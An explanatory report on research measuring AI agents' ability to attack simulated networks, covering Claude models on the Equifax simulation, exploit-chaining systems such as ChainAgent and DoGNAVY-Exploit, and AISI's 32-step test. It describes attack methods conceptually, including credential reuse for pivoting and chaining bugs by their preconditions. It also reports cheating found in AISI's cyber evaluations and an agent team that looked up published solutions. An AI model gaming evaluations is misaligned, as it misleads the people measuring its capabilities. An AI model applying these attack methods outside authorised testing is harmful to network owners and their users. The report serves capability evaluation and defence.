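### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax simulation

For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, Anthropic tested its models on nine networks from the Incalmo research. It left out Incalmo itself because the models had improved. Instead, the models had a shell on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard hacking tools. Each model had five trials per network. At least one model obtained a critical asset on four of the nine networks. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the earlier models on almost every measure, and was the first to succeed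 on the Dumbbell network, which has 15 web servers running a vulnerable version of Apache Struts.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a closer comparison on the Equifax simulation.

| Stage | Claude Sonnet 3.5, plain shell | Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the targets | Searched its own machine and never scanned the network | Incalmo scanned the network on request | Scanned a web server in about two minutes |
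| Entering a web server | Not reached | Incalmo supplied the exploit | Recalled a known bug and wrote the exploit |
| Reaching the databases | Not reached | Incalmo found and used 48 sets of login details | Found login keys and went through the web server |
| Data taken | None | 48 database files | At least two database files |

Sonnet 3.5 stopped after concluding that its environment was too restricted. Sonnet 4.5 took data in two of five trials, so its true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. It is also unclear how much data the model took. The comparison lists "2+" files, but Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, that the model can take all of the simulated personal information.

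Sonnet 4.5 did two things that Sonnet 3.5 could not do alone. It identified the web server's software from the scan and, without looking anything up, wrote a working exploit for the 2017 Struts bug that the real Equifax attackers had used. It then used the web server as a relay to reach the databases, which did not accept connections from outside. The improvement was probably gradual, since Singer and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4, released between the two, took data from one of the databases with a plain shell.

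The result is weak evidence of how the model would handle an obscure or undiscovered flaw, because the test did not measure its ability to work out an exploit. The flaw it exploited here had been public for eight years, and the Equifax breach is so well documented that the model could have learned the whole route, as well as the first exploit, from its training data. The training data might also include a description of the simulation, because Singer and colleagues first published their paper in January 2025 and the data runs to July.

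Sonnet 4.5 also made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks. Anthropic had earlier reported that weaker models with Incalmo at least partly succeeded on nine of ten. So in late 2025, an older model with Incalmo could still attack more of these networks than a newer model without it. In the system card, Anthropic called the five failures evidence of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run mostly autonomous attacks. It also expected specialised attack software to become less necessary as models improved.

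### Claude Opus 4.6 on three platforms

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on more varied networks. The model ran in CAI, an open-source framework that gives a model a shell and standard hacking tools. CAI has no equivalent of Incalmo's five tasks, but the model could start further agents to share the work. A person sent the opening message and sometimes had to type "continue" when the agent paused. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, and some work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied one of the three platforms.

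On Hack The Box, a commercial training platform, Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags (hidden strings) in a 15-machine network called Dante. The older Opus 4.5 had captured all five flags in a two-machine network in 77 minutes. On eight networks from MHBench, Singer and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) in one-hour sessions. It also took control of the Windows account systems in both scenarios from CYBER RANGES, one modelled on a company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency.

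Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of 41% to 100%, but the two ends of the range measure different things. The 41% is the share of MHBench flags captured in an hour, while the second CYBER RANGES scenario took about 48 hours over five sessions. The first CYBER RANGES scenario counts as fully conquered, although the model captured only 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered. On MHBench, Opus 4.6 captured every flag on the four smaller networks, some on two larger ones and none on the remaining two.

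The researchers conclude that the model's capability mattered most. On Dante, Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags, Opus 4.5 captured eight, and a small model called alias2-mini captured one. Using several agents instead of one brought no confirmed improvement. One team of agents reached 19 flags, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14.

This is weak evidence about the models, because lost connections and other faults cut short eight of the ten Opus 4.5 runs. It is even weaker evidence about abstraction layers, because the researchers varied the model and the number of agents but never tested a layer that would carry out whole tasks.

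### Passwords in place of exploits

In the CYBER RANGES scenarios, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that every successful pivot, or move from one captured host to another, relied on credentials. The agent used default passwords, passwords reused across machines, and passwords left in files or extracted from captured hosts.

On the company network, the agent found a password for the outer firewall in a configuration file, logged in to the inner firewall and tunnelled through it. It then found that the security monitoring system still had its default passwords. That system could run commands on the machines it monitored, so the agent could use it to take over much of the network. In the second scenario, a single shared administrator password gave the agent access to six hosts it had been unable to reach.

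The finding covers only these two scenarios. Even there, the researchers list one host that the agent captured through a software flaw, and on MHBench it got in through known Struts bugs. The scenarios' designers also chose to include weak passwords, so the result partly reflects that choice. Still, the result shows that a model can cross a large network without the memory-corruption skill that ExploitBench measures.

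### What an AI defender changed

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then added a second agent to defend each network. It also ran on Opus 4.6 and had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords.

In the two-organisation scenario, the attacker captured none of the 15 hosts. The defender detected it after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. On the company network, the attacker still won, but it needed 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and captured six hosts instead of 11. The defender had changed the passwords for the Windows accounts but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker read the new Windows passwords in that system's logs, which contained the commands that set them.

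These comparisons probably exaggerate the defender's effect. On the two-organisation network without a defender, the attacker captured only three hosts in its first session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, and eight in a session of more than 11 hours. The attacker captured no hosts in the defended run, but the researchers ended that run after just under seven hours, so those figures are a fairer comparison than the eventual total of 16. The attacker also captured nothing when the much weaker alias2-mini was defending, even though alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on its own machine. The researchers attribute this to the strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place.

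On the company network, an earlier undefended session had also ended with six hosts, after some workstations crashed, so the fall from 11 to six could be chance. The longer time is better evidence that the defender helped, though it comes from a single run.

The defenders looked most effective on two MHBench networks. Those with access to every host cut the number of flags the attacker captured to zero, from six of six on one network and 20 of 30 on the other. On the larger network, they did this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would take a real company's website offline.

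### Tests with models from mid-2026

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in ordinary coding software such as Codex and Claude Code. Its eight networks contain 156 hosts, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. Some networks also have antivirus software or a simulated defender. The agents received only the address of the entry point and had two hours. GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of the tasks per attempt, and 43.9% in at least one of three attempts. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 15.0% and 22.0%, excluding 12 runs in which it refused to continue. When agents were also given a map of the network and details of its weaknesses, the best average rose to 46.3%.

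GPT-5.5 could sometimes break in without a ready-made exploit. On one network, it failed to get into a service with the public exploit collection Metasploit, but succeeded in another attempt by writing its own exploit. But the agents spent many steps on hosts with no weakness and did not search captured machines thoroughly. In one failed attack, they took over a company wiki but missed the passwords that would have led them to a source code server and the next target.

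In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to assemble 1,148 test networks, each requiring three break-ins in sequence. They kept only networks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had completed with ready-made exploits and instructions. They then gave four models one hour per network without those exploits or instructions, and varied how much information the models had about the target.

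| Model | Entry address and goal | With a network map | With the services, known bugs and required passwords as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map helped only a little, while the details of services and bugs roughly tripled the success rate. The models evidently had more trouble working out what was vulnerable than navigating the network. Incalmo gave its models similar help by matching known exploits to each host.

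Jiang and colleagues stress that, even with all this information, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that completed the first break-in failed later. However, most of the failed runs failed at the first break-in, and the later break-ins were not harder than the first. Kimi-K3 succeeded at 74% of first break-ins and 87% of the second and third ones it reached, and the other models show the same pattern. This is probably partly because agents get past the first host more often on easier networks.

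Neither test included Claude Mythos Preview. CyberScoop reports that a newer version of that model completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, on a small network without defenders.

### Model strength and the abstraction layer

Better models can now do part of Incalmo's work, but they have not made such a layer unnecessary. Singer and colleagues tested models from roughly the same period with and without the layer, and concluded that the layer mattered more than the size of the model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they made a different comparison, in which they kept the tools the same and changed the model.

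The tests also measured success differently. Singer and colleagues required only one critical asset per network for success, which is much easier than capturing most of the flags. Applying that standard to the other tests gives a rough comparison.

| Model and software | Networks tested | Networks where it obtained at least one asset or flag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain shell | 40, with 22 to 50 hosts | 3 |
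| Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo | The same 40 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain shell | 9, with 25 to 50 hosts | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CAI | 8, with 2 to 30 hosts | 6 |

The first two rows show how much the layer helped one model on the same networks. The last row suggests that a stronger model can make up much of the difference, though some of the networks in that test were far smaller. The Equifax network, for example, had six hosts instead of the original 50. CAI alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because it obtained nothing when Singer and colleagues tested it on their original ten networks.

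Newer models still benefit from some of what Incalmo provided. When Opus 4.6 worked for more than eight hours, CAI had to shorten the record of earlier steps, and the agent lost passwords and ran scans again. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reduced the problem by having the agent save its findings in a separate file for each host, much as Incalmo stored what the attacker knew.

Ready-made exploits still help. In a sample of 200 candidate networks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 89 (44.5%) on its first attempt when Jiang and colleagues supplied exploits and instructions. Without them, it completed 36.2% of the final test networks, even with the bugs named. The real benefit is probably larger than this difference, because some of the 200 candidates may have had no workable route, while every final network had one.

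Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Adversary* that models attacking a Windows network completed more tasks when an expert wrote the plan. The models still failed often, largely because they ran commands incorrectly, lost track of passwords or encountered faults in the test environment. Mamun and colleagues object that layers such as Incalmo hide these errors from anyone measuring what a model can do alone. That is a good reason to test without a layer, but a real attacker could use one.

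However, a library of ready-made actions is not enough. Singer and colleagues also ran Caldera without an AI model, and it largely failed on their ten networks despite having more than 1,000 actions. An attacker still has to decide where to look next, and newer models remain weak at this. On an MHBench network called Enterprise A, Opus 4.6 failed to capture ten flags because it never found the service that led to the databases. Older models using Incalmo had missed the inner part of Enterprise B in much the same way.

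The most useful experiment not yet done would be to run the same current model on these networks with and without Incalmo. Anthropic's two accounts of Sonnet 4.5 give only the results without it, so they don't show how much Incalmo would have helped on the five networks where the model failed.

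## Agents that record what each bug makes possible

Claude Opus 4.6 lost track of long attacks on simulated networks. Three systems from autumn 2026 try to keep agents from doing the same by storing a structured record outside the model's context. ChainAgent searches the source code of web applications for bugs that can be combined. DoGNAVY-Exploit turns known bugs into working exploits, and ChainGraph stores what an agent learns about a network in a database.

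All three treat chaining as a matching problem. Each bug has preconditions, which an attacker must meet before using it, and grants a capability, something the attacker can do afterwards. Bugs form a chain when the capability from one meets the precondition of the next.

### How the parts fit together

Suppose a company runs a website for managing projects, and the site has three features of interest to an attacker.

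| Part of the site | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| A public staff page that reveals account numbers | Nothing | The administrator's account number |
| A password reset that checks only the account number | An account number | Control of that account |
| An add-on installer that runs uploaded files | Control of an administrator's account | The ability to run code on the server |

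A stranger can take over the server by combining the leak, the installer and the password reset, even though the leak looks trivial and the installer works as its designers intended.

Each bug must provide exactly what the next one needs. If the password reset did not work on administrators' accounts, the attacker could take over ordinary accounts but could not reach the installer. A list of the site's weaknesses might look the same whether or not the reset worked on those accounts. Likewise, in the kernel chains that Claude Mythos Preview built, a leak supplies the memory location that a write needs.

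Thinking in this way also changes the search for bugs. Someone who starts from the installer needs an administrator's account, so they look at the password reset and then for anything that reveals account numbers. If they had listed bugs first and planned the attack later, they might already have dismissed a leak of account numbers as harmless.

### What real web chains look like

*CHAINAGENT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,251 public exploits and templates to learn how attackers combine web bugs in practice. A model broke each one into steps, and the researchers checked and corrected its work. They kept 386 in which one step made a later one possible.

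These chains average about 2.2 parts each (857 in total), so most have only two. In 366 of the chains (95%), the attacker ends up running code. That share may reflect the sources more than attackers in general, because collections such as Metasploit favour exploits that take over a machine.

In 49 chains (13%), one part is a harmless function of the application, which the researchers call a functional gadget. For example, a database flaw in FreePBX, software for running telephone systems, let an attacker add a scheduled task, which the normal scheduler then ran.

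A bug's type was a poor guide to what it would combine with. The same kind of database flaw can reveal a password in one application and write a file in another. Two parts of an attack connect through something they share. This was a credential in 45% of the links between bugs and a file in 20%. When a bug led to a harmless function, the link was most often an application setting (59%).

### Searching backwards from the goal

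ChainAgent takes the source code of an application written in PHP, a common language for websites, and a goal such as running code on the server. It starts a graph with only the goal and looks for bugs or harmless functions that would achieve it. For each one, a model reads the code and works out what an attacker would need to use it and what they would gain. For example, a check for administrator rights becomes a precondition, and a fixed folder name limits what a file-writing bug can do.

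ChainAgent then searches for something that could supply each precondition and for harmless functions that could make each capability more powerful. It uses patterns from the 386 real chains to help decide where to look first. It compares every new part with those already in the graph and links the ones that match. When it has no searches left, it assembles the chains and lists anything the attacker must already have.

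Wang, Li and colleagues compared ChainAgent with OpenAI's Codex on 15 PHP applications, with running code as the goal. They counted how many of 307 known parts of possible chains each system found. To measure skill at connecting bugs separately from skill at finding them, they also counted the links each system found between parts it had already identified.

| Model | Parts found by ChainAgent | Parts found by Codex | Links found by ChainAgent | Links found by Codex | Tokens used by ChainAgent, relative to Codex |
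|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 129 | 77 | 185 of 223 (83%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 2.1 times |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 132 | 115 | 107 of 162 (66%) | 44 of 109 (40%) | 8.2 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 137 | 55 | 90 of 151 (60%) | 23 of 38 (61%) | 8.1 times |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 40 | Not tested | 8 of 18 (44%) | Not tested |

The researchers emphasise that, with DeepSeek, ChainAgent found 4.4 times as many links as Codex. Much of that advantage comes from finding more parts, which gives it more links to find. With GLM, the two systems were equally good at connecting the parts they had, so ChainAgent's whole advantage came from finding more parts.

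ChainAgent also used far more tokens than Codex, which tended to stop early. The researchers did not test whether running Codex several times would have narrowed the gap. It might have, because different searches find different parts. ChainAgent's three models together found 234 of the 307 parts, but only 52 appeared in all three sets of results.

The 307 parts come from the tools' confirmed findings and previously documented bugs. The count leaves out undocumented parts that every tool missed, so ChainAgent's true share is probably lower than the 42% to 45% measured here.

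About 14% of the proposed links were wrong with DeepSeek and 34% with Qwen, so someone still has to test each chain. If such errors were independent, a chain with two links would be sound about 75% of the time with DeepSeek and 44% with Qwen.

### Finding bugs first and planning afterwards

The researchers then removed or changed one feature of ChainAgent at a time, using DeepSeek throughout.

| Version of ChainAgent | Parts found | Links found |
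|---|---|---|
| Complete | 129 | 185 of 223 (83%) |
| No explicit preconditions and capabilities | 79 | 12 of 54 (22%) |
| No harmless functions | 99 | 68 of 103 (66%) |
| No guidance from past chains when searching for bugs | 119 | 120 of 156 (77%) |
| No guidance from past chains when searching for harmless functions | 113 | 152 of 177 (86%) |
| Finds all the bugs first, then plans | 86 | 13 of 61 (21%) |

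The last version plans chains only after the search, which tests the central idea that what an unfinished chain still requires should guide the search. This version found 79 bugs that could lead to the goal, while the complete system found 108. Only 50 bugs were common to both. The complete system found 58 that the other version missed, but missed 29 that the other version found. Together, they found 137 different bugs.

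The fall in links is harder to explain. Wang, Li and colleagues say that a system with a fixed list of bugs cannot go back for a missing part. This explains the missing parts but not the missing links, because the link figures cover only parts the system had already found, and both versions matched them by the same method. One possible reason is that ChainAgent looks for a bug that meets a particular need, so its search often reveals the link along with the bug. The version that planned afterwards also did much worse than plain Codex with the same model (21% against 60%), so it may be a weak example of that approach. The experiment supports the joint search, but probably exaggerates its advantage.

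### Thirteen chains in thirty applications

ChainAgent also searched 30 popular PHP applications. It found 20 bugs in seven of them, and these bugs formed 13 chains. Nine of the chains let an attacker run code, and nine, including some of the same ones, used a harmless function. The researchers confirmed the bugs and chains on running software and reported them to the developers. Nine of the bugs had received CVE identifiers by publication.

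Three of the 13 chains, all in one application, begin with the same two bugs, so fixing either would break all three. Some chains require the attacker to start with considerable access. One of the code-execution chains needs an account with permission to change settings, and another needs an administrator's session. Wang, Li and colleagues do not say how many false alarms they discarded, or what Codex would have found in the same applications.

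ChainAgent does not test its chains as it searches. The researchers tried adding an agent to do this, but it took more than an hour on average to set up an application and produce a working exploit, so they left testing until the end.

### Trying several routes at once

DoGNAVY-Exploit attempts the step that ChainAgent leaves out, which is turning a known bug and an input that triggers it into a working exploit. Wang, Guo and colleagues (*DoGNAVY-Exploit*, 2026) designed it for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are cheaper than the leading closed ones, but they often get off track in long tasks.

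The system works in three stages: understanding the bug, finding the primitives it offers, and combining them into an exploit. In each stage, a planner proposes up to three routes and three agents try them in parallel. A controller accepts progress only with evidence from the running program.

Each agent receives only the advice written by human experts that is relevant to the current stage and its own role. The planner gets help choosing routes, while the other agents get practical techniques. A shared memory stores confirmed facts, useful code and assumptions that proved false.

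One ExploitGym task shows why failed routes are worth recording. The first three routes failed, two of them because the program stopped before it reached the suspected bug. The planner used this information to look for other routes, and one of four new ones gave the agents control of the program. Their exploit then worked on a local copy but not on the real target. A second round of attempts, which took account of the earlier failures, succeeded.

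Wang, Guo and colleagues compared the system with two simpler ways of running the same model, GLM-5.2. One was ReAct, a basic loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result, and the other was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

| Benchmark | ReAct | OpenCode | DoGNAVY-Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 40 capture-the-flag tasks | 33 | 35 | 39 |
| CVE-Bench: 40 web bugs that the model must find | 20 | 26 | 39 |
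| CVE-Bench: the same bugs, with information about them | 34 | 35 | 40 |

Each agent in DoGNAVY-Exploit runs on OpenCode, so the improvement over OpenCode comes from how the system organises the work. The improvement is largest when the model has to find the bug and therefore has the most routes to consider. However, the researchers count each run as one attempt even though three agents work on it together. Three separate runs of OpenCode would be a fairer comparison.

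On ExploitGym, DoGNAVY-Exploit solved 79 of 225 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 157 of 485 with the newer GLM-5.3. In published results, the same models running in Claude Code solved 39 and 130 of all 869 tasks. Comparing success rates would be misleading because the researchers' own experts chose the smaller sets. The totals are more informative, since the skipped tasks could only have added to DoGNAVY-Exploit's score. It solved at least 40 more tasks than Claude Code with GLM-5.2 and at least 27 more with GLM-5.3, although it had eight hours per task instead of six.

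These tasks mostly involve combining several primitives from one bug, so they are good evidence about long exploits but only indirect evidence about chains of separate bugs.

The researchers also removed each feature in turn on 40 ExploitGym tasks, using GLM-5.3.

| Version of DoGNAVY-Exploit | Tasks solved, out of 40 | Average cost per task | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 | $8.61 | 1 h 59 min |
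| No shared memory | 28 | $10.50 | 3 h 30 min |
| No separate stages | 24 | $14.30 | 3 h 6 min |
| No expert advice | 24 | $15.90 | 2 h 23 min |
| No parallel work | 18 | $13.95 | 2 h 8 min |

Parallel work made the biggest difference. It also lowered the cost, apparently because an agent working alone spent longer on dead ends. Memory had the smallest effect on the number of successes, and the difference between 30 and 28 could easily be chance. But without memory, successful attacks took 76% longer because the agents repeated work. On these tasks, memory seems to have saved time more than it made new attacks possible.

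### Was chaining waiting for a graph?

*Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026), the paper on ChainGraph, claims that AI agents can already chain exploits from beginning to end, and that the ability "was waiting on a graph, not on a smarter model". Dos Santos argues that agents lose track of an attack because they keep their findings in one long text. If they put the findings in a graph database instead, a standard query could find the path from a minor weakness to control of the network.

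The graph contains findings, passwords, accounts, machines and possible attack steps. Its connections record what each step requires and yields. ChainGraph automatically saves the output of every tool the agent runs, along with a cryptographic hash, and each finding must point to a saved output. Doubtful or rejected findings do not count towards a chain.

In the case study, a query returned an eight-item path from a medium-severity weakness to control of a Windows network's central accounts. The network was synthetic, and no AI agent took part. Dos Santos wrote the graph by hand, including all the connections, and acknowledges that how reliably a model could build one is an open question. The case study therefore shows that a database can find a path in a graph that already contains one, but not that an agent can discover the path.

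The evidence that the graph saves effort is also weak. Dos Santos estimates that the query result is 98% shorter than the full set of findings. But the full set is only about 3,500 tokens, which current models can easily read at once, so the problem the graph is meant to solve would hardly arise in an attack this small.

ChainGraph's design attaches saved outputs to findings, although Dos Santos writes that every connection on a path has one behind it. Nothing equivalent supports the claim that one finding makes the next step possible, and a chain is most likely to break at these connections. In the invented website above, an agent could prove that the password reset was faulty and still be wrong that it worked on administrators. A hash also shows only that nobody has changed the output since ChainGraph saved it, so an agent could still misread the output.

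A shortest-path query can also return a path that looks complete but supplies only one of two things a step needs, such as a password and access to a particular part of the network. ChainAgent addresses this when it assembles chains, by combining several parts to meet all of a step's needs.

In separate work, dos Santos (2026) tested live agents. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* benchmarks the attack software NeuroSploit on GOAD, a deliberately vulnerable network of five Windows machines. Models using NeuroSploit covered 96% to 100% of the attack techniques, while models working without it covered 21% to 54%. But NeuroSploit also supplies 22 specialised agents, seven planned attack chains and checks by a second model, so the benchmark doesn't show that a graph caused the difference. Dos Santos also developed NeuroSploit.

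The other two systems offer better evidence, but it is mixed. ChainAgent found almost no links without explicit preconditions and capabilities, so how an agent represents an attack clearly matters. But with the same graph, it found between 60% and 83% of links, depending on the model. In Claude Code, replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks solved, without any new system for recording what each bug makes possible.

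A graph is also neither sufficient nor always necessary. Models using Incalmo's attack graph failed completely when they had to choose among low-level actions, while Mythos Preview used ordinary coding software to build chains of up to four bugs. The claim is probably right that a good record helps an agent connect many findings, but wrong that models did not need to improve.

### Which failures remain

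*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed attacks by five earlier systems, which gives a sense of how much a better record could help. In 18% of the failures, the agent forgot something it had found, and in another 12% it completed separate stages but failed to join them. It committed to one route too soon in 16%, and kept exploring without acting in 12%. The remaining 42% came from missing tools, incorrect commands and gaps in knowledge.

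All three designs should reduce forgetting, but only for information the agent has recorded correctly. If a model misreads the code and gives a bug the wrong precondition, ChainAgent may miss a real chain or propose a false one. A permanent record could even make the mistake harder to correct.

DoGNAVY-Exploit has the best protection against false claims of success because its controller checks progress against the running program. ChainGraph makes it harder for an agent to invent a finding, but no harder for it to misjudge what the finding makes possible. ChainAgent relies on people to test its chains afterwards.

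DoGNAVY-Exploit also does the most to stop agents abandoning good routes, because it keeps several open at once. ChainAgent works through every search on its list, which probably helped it find more than Codex did. ChainGraph can show an agent the available routes, but the agent still has to choose one and follow it.

Choosing a route well depends partly on judging how difficult it will be, and Deng and colleagues attribute many of the planning failures to misjudged difficulty. They built an agent that estimates how many steps remain, how strong the evidence is, how much context it has used and how often similar attempts have worked. It took over four of the five machines on GOAD, while earlier systems took over at most two. Neither ChainAgent nor DoGNAVY-Exploit makes such an estimate, and ChainGraph can count only the steps already in its graph.

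## The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in which dozens of steps depend on one another. An agent that loses a password or misjudges a route may still capture one machine, but it will rarely finish such an attack. AISI usually gives each recent model ten attempts and the same budget, so its results are easier to compare than those from most other simulated networks.

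### The simulated company

The Last Ones has about 20 hosts in four subnetworks. TechInformed describes its 32 steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential attack. The model must first survey the network and attack web applications. It then has to steal login details, move between machines, reverse-engineer software and exploit a command-and-control system, which directs other machines remotely. Towards the end, it has to compromise the system that builds and releases the company's software, and finally copy out data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

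Several features make the network easier to attack than a real one. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start and has built in a route to the end. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also switches off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI has described internet access as standard in its cyber tests of this period, so the models could probably look up public tools and exploits.

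### Results from April to July 2026

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a later version of the same model. In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

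| Model and date of report | Average steps, out of 32 | Attempts that finished | True completion rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | About 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May | Not given | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May | Not given | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
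| Kimi K3, July | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of completed attempts. The intervals assume that the attempts were independent and had the same chance of success.

The two figures for GPT-5.5 come from separate reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's original result of two completions in ten attempts. In May, AISI changed this to three without explaining why. It presented the new figure as part of its "latest testing", so it may have run ten new attempts. The difference is too small to suggest that the model had changed. A model that completes the attack a quarter of the time would succeed exactly twice in ten attempts 28% of the time and exactly three times 25% of the time.

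By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the two most reliable had done so in six and seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 was well behind them, but Moonshot AI has since released it for anyone to download, which makes its use harder to control. Kimi K3 also finished the network attack despite failing to run its own code on any of the 41 V8 bugs in ExploitBench, while the leading models did so on 20 bugs on average. This supports the view that attacking a network and exploiting memory bugs require different skills.

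In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In its April and May results for The Last Ones, it did not say whether any of the completed attempts involved cheating.

### Why averages and completions differ

A model that completes all 32 steps in half its attempts and none in the rest averages 16 steps, the same as a model that always stops after 16. Only the first model ever takes over the whole network. Counting completed attempts distinguishes the two models, but it gives an attempt that stopped one step short the same score as one that failed immediately.

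The April results show why both figures are useful. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, including 96 in the three attempts that completed all 32 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the models therefore came from the three complete attempts.

GPT-5.5 averaged nearly the same number of steps as Mythos Preview at the full budget, according to a chart reproduced by The Decoder. Since GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice, its failed attempts would have averaged between 19 and 20 steps, slightly more than those of Mythos Preview. The averages give little reason to rank either model above the other.

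Averages can also make progress look more even than it is. TechInformed notes that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so going from step 16 to step 22 may be a larger improvement than going from step 1 to step 7. A partial attack can still do harm, because a model that stops at step 17 may already have stolen passwords that a human intruder could use.

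### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview's completions rose from three to six, but the ranges in the table overlap so much that its true completion rate might not have changed. If the nine completions had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, one checkpoint would have led the other by at least three about 37% of the time.

Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI says the checkpoint had stronger cyber results in general, and it finished a second range that the earlier version had not. But the results on The Last Ones alone do not show how much better it was. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%.

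Zero completions are also weak evidence that a model can't finish. For Opus 4.6, zero completions are compatible with a true completion rate of up to 31%, so it might have finished eventually if AISI had kept repeating the test. However, its average of 16 steps suggests that it rarely came close.

The samples are smaller still for some older models. For Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI ran 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to 100 million. It stopped testing GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million.

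### Where attempts stalled

AISI has published few details about the steps at which particular models failed. The clearest case is the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which stalled at step 11 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled.

AISI cautions that the record of progress does not show why the model stalled. The model might lack the technical skill for the next step or be unable to keep planning and acting over such a long attack. Starting the model at step 12 with everything it needs from the earlier steps would help distinguish between these explanations. If it still failed there, it would probably be because it lacked the skill for that step.

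The same uncertainty applies to Mythos Preview's failed attempts. Their average of about 18 steps could mean that many stopped at one difficult point, or that some failed early and others near the end. AISI's charts show the range between the best and worst attempts, but neither post on the model describes what went wrong in each failed attempt.

### How progress grows with the token budget

AISI usually limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. A model that rereads 100,000 tokens of earlier work at every turn would reach the limit in about 1,000 turns.

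*More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI had tested finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test with a lower limit would have recorded no completions, even for models that could finish with more tokens. GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 were never tested with as many as 30 million tokens, though such early models would probably have failed anyway.

A minimum of this size is consistent with what AISI found on shorter tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. The relationship AISI fitted to its own tasks and METR's implies that a 20-hour task would need roughly eight to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. This relationship varies considerably between tasks, so it gives only a rough estimate of the tokens a particular attack requires.

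Because an attempt needs a minimum number of tokens to finish, several short attempts cannot replace one long one. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on AISI's evidence none of the ten would finish, because each would start from the beginning and run out of tokens.

A larger token budget made little difference to earlier models. AISI says they often stopped making progress because they lost track of their work, could not recover from mistakes or planned poorly over long periods. Newer models benefit more. On AISI's shorter tasks, the leading models could complete tasks of about two hours 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same success rate with 50 million.

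In April, Mythos Preview's average was still rising when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep improving with more. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by AISI researchers, found that the newer checkpoint had levelled off at a high average, short of all 32 steps. It found that Sonnet 4.5 had also levelled off, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving.

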